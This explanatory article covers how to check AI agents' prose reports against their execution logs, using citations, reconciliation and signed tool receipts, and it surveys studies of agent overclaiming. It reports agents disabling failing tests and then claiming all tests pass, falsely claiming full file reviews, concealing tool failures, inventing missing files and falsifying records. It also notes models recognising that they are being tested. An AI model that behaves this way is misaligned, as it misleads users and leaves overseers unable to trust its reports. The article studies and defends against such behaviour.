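# Checking AI agents' reports against their execution logs with citations and reconciliation

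## The report, the log and the checks between them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools to read files, run commands and call outside services, often over dozens or hundreds of steps. When it finishes, it usually writes a short prose report of what it did. The software that runs the agent keeps a log of each action and its result. The report and the log can disagree, so researchers have begun to design systems that link each statement in the report to the log entries behind it and automatically flag statements that the log does not support. The value of such a system depends on how much false reporting it catches and which kinds it misses.

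### Who writes what

The model in an AI agent relies on a separate program to run every operation. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers building on its Claude models, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the operation and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. A tool call is one request together with the program's execution of it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes loops that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

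The program has to handle every request and result, so it can save them as a log. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, each result includes the identifier of the call that produced it, and a report can later cite that identifier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves to disk whatever passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, but deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default. The model supplies the requests in a log, and the software supplies the results and the order of events.

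A log is not always independent of the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a document agent sends emails and also writes its own log, so the independent record has to come from the mail gateway that every external message must pass through. Some designs go further and use receipts, which are log entries signed by the software that runs the tools so that the model cannot forge them.

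The model writes the whole report, and nothing in the basic loop compares it with the log. Yet people read the report rather than the log. One reason is the volume of an agent's activity. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this volume can exceed what users are able to follow, and that the evidence is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. Product design also steers people towards the report. Claude Code keeps detailed tool use behind a keyboard shortcut and collapses some calls into a single line such as "Called slack 3 times", according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a "focus view" that shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tools and the final response.

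For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found that the developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming a long task in a fresh session also depends on the record left by the previous session, so a false statement that the first reader misses may never be checked again.

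### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to review six billing files, fix a rounding bug and run the tests. The log has eight entries, each recording one tool call with its inputs, output, time and an identifier.

| Entry | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | List the billing files | Six file names |
| E2 | Read invoice.py | Contents of the file |
| E3 | Read tax.py | Contents of the file |
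| E4 | Search for "round(" | Lines from invoice.py, tax.py and refund.py |
| E5 | Edit tax.py | Edit saved |
| E6 | Run the tests | 41 pass, 2 fail |
| E7 | Edit the test file to skip the two failing tests | Edit saved |
| E8 | Rerun the tests | 41 pass, 2 skipped |

The agent then reports: "I reviewed all six files. I fixed the rounding bug in tax.py. All 43 tests pass. I changed no other files." Each sentence contains at least one claim, meaning a statement that somebody could check, and something is wrong with each one.

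"I reviewed all six files" is a scope claim, a statement that the work covered all of something. The agent opened two files, saw a few lines of refund.py in a search, and saw only the names of the other three. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately lenient test for agents that review sets of files. A file counts as touched if a tool call brings even one line unique to that file into the agent's context. By that test, the agent touched three of the six files.

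The sentence about the rounding bug makes two claims. E5 supports the action claim, that the agent edited tax.py, but nothing in the log supports the outcome claim, that the bug is gone. Two tests failed right after the edit, and because the agent never ran them beforehand, the log cannot show whether the edit broke them, failed to fix them or had nothing to do with them. The bug may well be fixed even so. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, describes a similar real case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

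"All 43 tests pass" is false, because E8 records 41 passes and two tests that did not run. It is probably the most damaging of the four sentences for a developer who takes test results as proof.

E7 contradicts "I changed no other files", which is a non-action claim, a statement that something was not done. Such claims are hard to verify even when true, because no single log entry can establish one. Confirming this one would take a complete log that contains no other edits.

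Now suppose the agent had written "41 tests pass, none fail". That would match E8 but still mislead the reader, because the agent had switched off the two failing tests one step earlier. This is an omission, meaning that the report leaves out something in the log that the reader needed to know. Comparing the sentence with E8 would not reveal it.

### Support and overclaiming

Log entries support a claim when they are enough to establish it. Deciding what is enough takes judgement. Yang and colleagues require the evidence to fit the claim's scope, its conditions and the state of the thing it describes. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the code. They label a claim unfaithful if applicable evidence contradicts it or if it goes identifiably beyond what the records establish.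 They don't label a claim unfaithful merely because a test is missing, and they leave it unresolved if the records can't settle it.

Careful people can still disagree about whether a log supports a claim. One agent in the same study reported that an installation command had generated a file. The annotators accepted this because the file was absent beforehand, the command succeeded, and that command normally creates such a file. The automatic detector flagged the claim because the agent never looked for the file afterwards.

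Overclaiming means reporting work or results that the log does not support, whatever the intent. Smyth and colleagues' test for it does not require guessing the agent's motive or depend on whether the delivered work is any good. Their definition is narrower, though, because it requires the agent's own context to contradict the claim. *AgentSWE* likewise counts a completion report against an agent only where the records contradict it. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond the evidence for them, and they found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 sampled reports. The claim "I fixed the rounding bug" would pass under a contradiction-only rule but would probably fail under Yang and colleagues' rule, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret a rate of overclaiming.

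### From the log to the reader

A report in free prose is easy to follow, but readers can't check it without opening the log. A machine-generated list of actions, or a summary of one such as the "32 tool calls, 3 files modified" in Augment Code's *Agent Turn Summary* (2025), comes directly from the log but doesn't show whether a bug was fixed. The hybrid design keeps the prose and links it to the log.

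The first step is recording, and the agent should take no part in it. The software saves each call and its result under an identifier. For existing transcripts, Sun and colleagues do the equivalent with fixed code and no language model, joining each call to its result as one unit of evidence. The agent then writes its report with citations, which point from each claim to the log entries offered as support, as in "I edited tax.py (E5)". Next, a program or another model splits the report into single claims, because a sentence like the one about the rounding bug can be half true.

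Next, the system matches each claim to entries in the log. It fetches the entry the agent cited, or searches the log for relevant entries if the citation is missing or wrong.

Then the system checks whether the matched entries support the claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a working version of this stage. SAURON grades agents' work, and the claims it checks come from an investigating model instead of the agent's own report, but the same procedure can be applied to reports. Each claim arrives with a type and a pointer to its source. SAURON compares exact claims, such as a stored amount, mechanically. It sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the answer. If SAURON cannot retrieve the source, it rejects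 the claim and returns the reason. In the billing case, a mechanical rule could compare "43 pass" with the 41 in E8, but a person or model would have to interpret "reviewed" before E2, E3 and E4 could count for or against that claim.

A claim that fails a check gets a flag, which the last stage shows to a person, ideally next to the relevant log entry. Yang and colleagues describe a case where this would have helped. An agent ran a program that scans code for errors, filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". That line shows only that a scan finished, and a later check found a formatting error. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* documents a looser version of this stage in Claude Code, called "You should know", which is off by default. When a user turns it on, a side agent rereads the conversation from time to time and posts a short note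 if it finds something the user may have missed, such as a result that looks wrong. It does not check the report claim by claim.

The checks so far go from the report to the log. Reconciliation compares the two in both directions, to find claims without log entries and important entries without claims. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for auditing evaluations of agents, states the need for both a sufficient record for each claim and a committed set of records that makes omissions visible. A system that goes through the log and checks whether the report accounts for each edit will flag E7. It could therefore catch "41 tests pass, none fail", which looks correct in every check that starts from the report.

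### Measuring a check

A check's detection rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, which for a check that flags faults means the share of flags that point to a real fault. Yang and colleagues tested their own detector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones, and 91% of its flags were right. They scored it against their own annotations, so a false claim that they overlooked isn't counted as a miss.

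A check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how often agents overclaim. Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one into which they had injected a fault. It caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Because half the runs were faulty, nearly all its flags were correct. If only 20 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the same rates would yield about 19 correct flags and 20 false ones, so about half the flags would be wrong.

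## How often agents report work they did not do

Estimates of how often agents overclaim range from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers set different tasks and counted different things. The best evidence on tasks the agent could have finished comes from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review jobs that Smyth and colleagues gave to twelve models.

### How OverclaimBench works

Three of the five jobs involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a go/no-go decision on a payments release (221 files). The other two involve text: vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off and turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan. The prompt includes an instruction to report how the agent scoped its review, and puts no pressure on the agent to cheat or conceal anything.

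An agent can read every file in a job. The researchers checked that each job fits within the amount of text each of the eight proprietary models can take in at once, and the largest job fills 76% of the smallest limit. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding products, and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code jobs. This left 1,140 runs.

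A script that uses no model determines which files the agent read at least part of. It lists every line that appears in only one of the job's files, then searches for those lines in the results of the agent's tool calls, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. As in the billing example, one matching line is enough to count a file as read. Files read by subagents, which the main agent starts and gives part of the work, also count.

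A touched file may still be mostly unread. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the agent's final message and any saved brief, together with the list of touched and untouched files. It does not see the log. The code has already determined what the agent read, so the judge only has to interpret the agent's wording and decide whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. A claim counts as false only if it asserts that the agent read certain files in full, at least one of those files is untouched, and no caveat elsewhere excuses the gap.

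### What the agents read and what they reported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete runs. Agents made explicit false claims in 35.9% of all runs.

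| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Kept silent | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
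| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

A system that tests each claim against the log can catch an agent that falsely says it read every file. If the agent simply doesn't mention the files it skipped, every sentence in its report may pass. About a third of the misleading reports misled by omission, and for Grok-4.6 it was 54 out of 62.

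Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments release and told the user that its review was "not a sample". It failed to report a defect in one of the files it skipped. False claims were roughly as common in runs that had covered under 10% of the material as in runs that had missed very little.

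A silent report could mislead with a true statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. Other reports disclosed what the agent had not read. In one review of the proofs, Opus 5 gave the number it had read line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

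### What the false claims hid

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each job to see whether an incomplete review had left the user worse off. Before the runs, they recorded every line an agent would need to read to find each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it when they repaired the defect or withheld one of those files.

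Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they could have found. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4%, and those that did not mention their gaps missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted their gaps missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial. These figures pool jobs of unequal difficulty, so some of the differences may come from the jobs rather than the kind of report. The link between reading and finding defects is much firmer, as agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the necessary lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

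In some runs where a model was asked to sign off on a single faulty proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then certified the proof. In those runs, the model also said that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A log would show that the model opened the file and received every line, which would appear to support its claim of a careful check. This makes the false report harder for a log-based checker to catch than one about a file the model never opened.

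### Handing work to subagents

In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents for substantial parts of the work or not to use them. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage without improving honesty. But because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600. A user would be misled less often overall, but would have even less reason to trust an incomplete review that came without a warning. The rise in the misleading share came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already close to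 100%. For Opus 5, the comparison is based on only six incomplete reviews with subagents.

When a main agent delegates reading to subagents, it may make false claims because it is describing files it did not read itself. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Delegation also makes reports harder to check, because a checker that sees only the main agent's calls would flag true claims about files that subagents had read.

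### How far the figures can be trusted

The judge's verdicts were consistent. Smyth and colleagues had it assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the missing work, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4%. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, however, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. The judge is also a Claude model, and some of the agents it assessed were other Claude models. In its favour, it answers a narrow question, and the paper prints 17 runs with the agents' own words beside the record of what they opened. The researchers chose those runs for their clarity, so they provide little evidence about borderline cases.

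A bigger limitation is that the benchmark has only five jobs, which the researchers made large and intricate partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore describes long, tedious reviews and should not be applied to a request to fix one function. The researchers also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. OverclaimBench measures claims about scope, so it gives no rate for other kinds of overclaiming, such as reporting a false test result or attaching a real number to the wrong experiment.

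### When the task cannot be done

Agents also misreport when something prevents them from doing the work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they had deliberately obstructed. They count a report as deceptive, whether or not the agent intended to deceive, if someone who saw only the final report would judge the task a success but someone who saw the full record would judge it a failure.

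| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | No mention of the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | A definite answer anyway | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable but a similar one is nearby | Undisclosed use of the other file | 54% | 3–90% |
| There is no download tool | No mention of the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
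| The file to download does not exist | No mention of the failure | about 60% | 0–83% |

In the two download tasks, some agents invented the missing document, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. This happened in 22% of cases when the download tool was missing and in about 45% when the file did not exist. An agent counted as honest if it hinted, in either its answer or the invented file, that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 scored zero on every measure for the nonexistent file because it consistently labelled its invented files as synthetic, but it failed to mention a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases.

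A checker with access to the log should easily catch many of these cases, such as when the log says "Dose found: None" but the answer confidently states a dose. Invented files are more dangerous because a later log entry does show the agent reading a file with the right name. The checker has to trace the file back to the step that created it.

These rates describe 2025 models facing failures the researchers had arranged, so they measure how agents respond to an obstacle, not how often they encounter one. GPT-5 judged the answers, including its own.

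More recent results suggest the newest models can be much better at recognising failure, at least when the question is simple. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot and are told to finish by calling a function that records whether they succeeded. This yes-or-no verdict is much easier to get right than a page of prose about a long review. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, correctly reported the outcome of 68 of its 75 attempts, and the counts imply that these included 14 of its 20 failures. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did so for 42 of 75, partly because 21 of its attempts never reached the closing call.

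### What developers complain about

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. It looks for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model proposed 29,896 such episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half because the conversation did not support them. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% to be genuine.

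Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, or roughly 3,600. Because one session can contain several of these episodes, the study recorded them in at most about 18% of sessions. The true share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because the method counts only problems that a developer noticed and wrote about. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% of reports came from checking the underlying records rather than relying on complaints.

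In a typical episode, the agent describes a feature as finished and the developer replies that it still does not work. The log may neither support nor contradict such a claim, as with "I fixed the rounding bug" in the billing example, so only a checker that requires evidence would flag it. About 28% of the reporting episodes also involved a broken instruction. In these, the agent reported that it had met a condition set by the developer despite visible evidence to the contrary, such as a missing file, so they should be easier to catch.

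Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate reporting makes up a growing share of complaints. But total complaints per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not establish that false reports are becoming more common. When the researchers analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either group. The growing share may mean only that agents' code has improved faster than their accounts of it.

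### What the developers of the models measure

AI companies now measure false reporting themselves, and some of their numbers look far more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes results from an automatic classifier that flags training episodes in which the model's final account contradicts what it did. On the same set of training environments, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison.

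The same classifier flagged 0.20% of episodes across all of Claude Fable 5's training. Smyth and colleagues found explicit false claims in 39% of Fable 5's runs, a rate almost 200 times as high. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks and methods. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, even though it would miss others, and applied it to a broad mix of training tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose jobs where a false claim of full coverage was tempting and checked every file. The classifier's rates are useful for comparing one Claude model with another, but as predictions of how many false reports a checker will face in long reviews, they would be far too low.

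Anthropic also runs an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which a second model scores the behaviour. One score covers "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 scored better on this than earlier models. It scored about the same as other recent models on two related measures, important omissions and failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour. If the scores are right, Anthropic has made more progress on false statements than on omissions, which are harder for a checker to catch.

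Anthropic warns that the absolute values of these scores are hard to interpret. The models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers little estimate of how this awareness changes the models' behaviour, so the audit could make them look more honest than they are in use.

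According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June card, Anthropic ran an earlier, more direct test in which models summarised a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Fable 5 did much worse in OverclaimBench, which suggests that a model that is honest about failed tests is not necessarily honest about unread files. A model can report a failed test by repeating what is in the log, but an unread file leaves no entry, so the model has to compare what it did with what the user asked for.

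OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours that the company found in coding traffic, as Smyth and colleagues report.

### Why agents overclaim

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that sees only a persuasive final report cannot tell whether the work was done, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits a gap. As tasks become longer and more tedious, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little.

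The most direct support comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed false claims by o3, its 2025 reasoning model, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the problem, which is consistent with that explanation. But the GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Either the training on impossible tasks did not carry over to tedious ones, or other parts of training counteracted it. Smyth and colleagues did not test the effect of training, so their results cannot settle the question.

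Anthropic's training records add some circumstantial evidence. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model referred to a grader in most long coding episodes, even though the prompts had not mentioned one. A model that thinks about its grader could tailor what it writes to that grader. However, Anthropic does not believe that most of these episodes involved gaming, and the finding does not link thoughts about graders to false reports.

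Smyth and colleagues also raise the possibility that the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from reporting it as done, and the difference would appear only later, on harder tasks. Anthropic's classifier found some false reports during training, which is evidence that models did not always do the work. But these reports were rare by the classifier's narrow standard, so models may still have almost always done the work they reported.

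Other explanations hold that the agent misunderstands its situation. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch because it arrives as one more line of text with no instruction about what to do next. This is plausible, but failure to notice cannot fully explain the behaviour, because their own logs show agents recording that a search had found nothing and then answering anyway. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes the same puzzle in simulated physical settings, where some agents reported success after making no progress. These agents may have misjudged the state of the task, or they may have reported success as a default way to stop, and their behaviour alone was not enough to tell which.

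Agents may also stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a finding from the SeekBench benchmark that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the runs examined. Stopping early is a better explanation for unfinished work than for false reports about that work. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48% of the episodes of inaccurate reporting in the field data.

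The strongest causal evidence concerns the user's instructions, which Guo and colleagues varied experimentally. Many of their tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which made it hard for the agent to report that a file would not open. Removing this requirement reduced the share of answers that concealed the failure from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Removing a follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download a file and report back, had a smaller effect.

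Concealment also fell when the researchers told the same three models not to guess or simulate and to report any problem promptly. It dropped from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The models could evidently report many of the failures they had been concealing. Adding a sentence to the prompt is an easy improvement, but someone else still has to find the remaining failures.

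## What a log can prove

A checker can find these failures only if the log is detailed enough to show them. A citation supports a report's claim only as well as the log entry it points to, and even a genuine entry can prove very little.

### What an entry must contain

Each log entry needs a unique, permanent identifier. An entry's position in the transcript is a poor substitute because the position can change when the software shortens or rearranges the conversation.

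The entry also needs the call's inputs. In the billing example, "41 pass, 2 skipped" means little to a reader who cannot see which test command the agent ran. A command that ran only one easy test could have produced a perfect score.

The log also needs the full output, which was missing when an agent filtered a code scan down to one line and reported "All clean".

The time of each call shows which version of the work a result describes. The first test run, E6, is evidence about the edited tax.py only because it ran after the edit. If several agents work at once, the order of lines in the log file may not show this, so each entry should record when its call started and finished.

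Exit status is the number a command returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. A program can read it without interpreting prose. Test runners commonly return zero even when tests are skipped, so E8 would look like a clean pass if judged by exit status alone.

Finally, the entry should name the agent or subagent that made the call. Without the name, a checker cannot tell whether "I read the file" describes the main agent's work or another agent's.

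### A signed receipt, field by field

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a signed receipt for every tool call and checks an agent's claims against the receipts. After performing a call, the runtime (the software around the model) creates and stores the receipt, then passes the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. The model does not receive the full receipt or the secret signing key.

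Basu's example is a search of a user's email that returned three messages.

| Field | Contents | Covered by the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this receipt | Yes |
| Tool name | "email_search" | Yes |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the search parameters | Yes |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the raw output | Yes |
| Result count | 3 | No |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
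| Time | When the call took place, in milliseconds | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |
| Signature | A code computed from the signed fields and the key | – |

The two fingerprints are SHA-256 hashes, which are short strings computed from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find different data with the same hash. NabaOS puts the search parameters into a standard form before hashing them, so that trivial differences in layout do not change the hash.

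The signature uses HMAC, which combines a hash with a secret key. The runtime joins the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and time into one string and computes a code from that string and the key. To check a receipt, it repeats the calculation. If anyone has altered any of those five fields, the codes will not match.

A model cannot invent a valid receipt because it lacks the key needed to compute the signature. In practice, an invented receipt fails before the signature matters, because the checker can't find the cited identifier in the runtime's records. The signature mainly protects genuine receipts from later alteration. Neither safeguard stops a model from attaching a genuine identifier to a false claim, since the model receives the identifiers along with the tool outputs.

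Basu writes that changing the receipt's result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula does not include the count, the facts or the duration. Somebody with access to the stored receipts could change the 3 to a 5 and the signature would still verify. This matters because NabaOS compares claims with the count and the facts. Signing those fields would make such a change detectable. So would keeping the raw output, because a checker could confirm that it matches the signed hash and recount the messages.

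A hash can show that a saved copy of an output is exact, but a checker cannot recover an unsaved output from its hash. If the log for E8 held only a hash, a checker could not learn from it that two tests had been skipped. A matching hash also does not show that the output was correct.

The printed receipt also lacks an exit status and the name of the agent that made the call, and no field links it to the previous receipt. The runtime is supposed to create exactly one receipt per call, but if someone deleted a receipt, the signatures on the others would still verify. This is most serious for claims that an agent didn't do something, such as "I changed no other files", because only a complete log can support them. A signed sequence number would reveal a receipt missing from the middle, but a checker would need to know the final number to notice that the last few were gone.

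### Who has to trust the log

Basu designed NabaOS to catch a model that fabricates a tool call, misstates an output, or cites a source it never fetched. The threat model excludes tools that return wrong data, faulty reasoning from correct data, and attackers who obtain the key.

HMAC uses the same key to sign and to verify, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable for a company that checks its own agents, but a customer or regulator would have to trust the company. A public-key signature would let outsiders verify a receipt without being able to forge it, though the company would still control what its software signed.

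An editable log is adequate for debugging, where one party both produces and reads it, but not for an audit, where the reader may have reason to distrust the producer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. The descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed did not report signing or any other protection against later changes, though some systems may have protections that their developers did not describe.

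In tests, researchers have caught agents falsifying records, so the log must be stored where the agent cannot write, and the signing key must be out of reach of the agent's tools. A coding agent that can run commands usually has the same access as the account it runs under. The recording software therefore needs a separate account or machine, and the agent's working folder is a poor place for the only copy of the log.

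### Standards for recording

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for recording what software does, so developers do not have to invent their own. A trace in this format consists of timed records called spans, one for each operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for calls to language models, including the type of any error and, where available, an identifier for the conversation. The project's list of fields also includes an identifier, arguments and result for each tool call.

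A trace can follow these conventions and still contain too little to cite. Recording the messages sent to the model, which include tool results, is optional, and the software may filter or shorten them. OpenTelemetry warns that these messages are likely to contain sensitive information, which is a good reason for caution, but omitting them leaves a checker with less evidence. The conventions define the tool result field as the result of a successful call. That definition leaves unclear where to record the output of a failed call, which is often the output a checker needs most. The conventions for model calls are still marked as in development, so the fields may change.

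PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording how things came to exist, distinguishes entities, such as files, from activities, such as a test run, and from the agents responsible for them. In the billing example, a PROV record could show that E6 used the version of tax.py that E5 had produced, and that E6 generated the result "41 pass, 2 fail". A checker could then see which version of the code the result describes. This link would have exposed the mistake in the case where an agent reported a healthy deployment based on an older version.

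*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends PROV to AI agents and links their prompts, responses and decisions to the rest of a scientific workflow and its later results. The team wanted to trace errors that spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. These links can help a checker follow a wrong value back to the step that introduced it.

None of these formats establishes whether an entry supports a claim. PROV has relations for use, generation and derivation, but Wang and colleagues note that it has none for support or contradiction, because those require comparing the contents of two items. They classify links by their origin. The runtime can record a link directly, such as the link between a test run and its output. A person or a model can infer a link afterwards, for example by judging that the output contradicts a claim. The agent can also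 declare a link itself, for example by writing a citation. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, since an agent can cite an entry that does not support its statement.

Most logs also don't record what caused an event. As with the two failing tests in the billing example, showing that an edit caused a failure requires more evidence, such as a test run without the edit.

Wang and colleagues found that few formats include everything a full check would need, such as tool calls and their outputs, stored memories, messages between agents, the claims in the final answer and changes to outside systems. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests all of these together. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points and coded them without an independent second reader, so their findings are a fair guide to the field but don't cover all of it.

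Keeping more also creates a privacy problem. A full trace may contain passwords, private documents and customer data, and deleting these can remove what a checker needs. Wang and colleagues raise the option of signing a trace's structure, meaning its entries, links and order. This could show whether entries were deleted or rearranged without disclosing their contents, although a checker would still need the contents to test most claims.

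### Where logs have gaps

Shortened output causes two problems. If the log keeps only the first part of a long test result, the failure may be in the missing part. If the software shortens a file before passing it to the model, the log may hold the whole file even though the model saw only some of it. When the tool's output differs from what reached the model, a log should keep both, because checking "all tests pass" requires the first and checking "I read the whole file" requires the second. A hash of the raw output, like the one in a NabaOS receipt, would not show that the software had trimmed the text before the model saw it.

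A log of tool calls also omits much of what those calls cause. One command can start a script that edits fifty files, and the log will show one entry. Even running the tests could change a file in the billing folder. To prove that the agent changed nothing else, the software would have to compare the folder before and after the job and rule out changes by people or other programs working there at the same time.

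Subagents create another gap if the software keeps their calls in separate logs. The main log may then hold only the request to a subagent and the subagent's answer, which is a model's report. If the main agent cites that answer, the citation is evidence that the subagent claimed to have read a file, not that it did. The software can fix this by tagging every call with the IDs of the agent that made it and the request that started that agent. A checker can then trace the citation to the original call that read the file.

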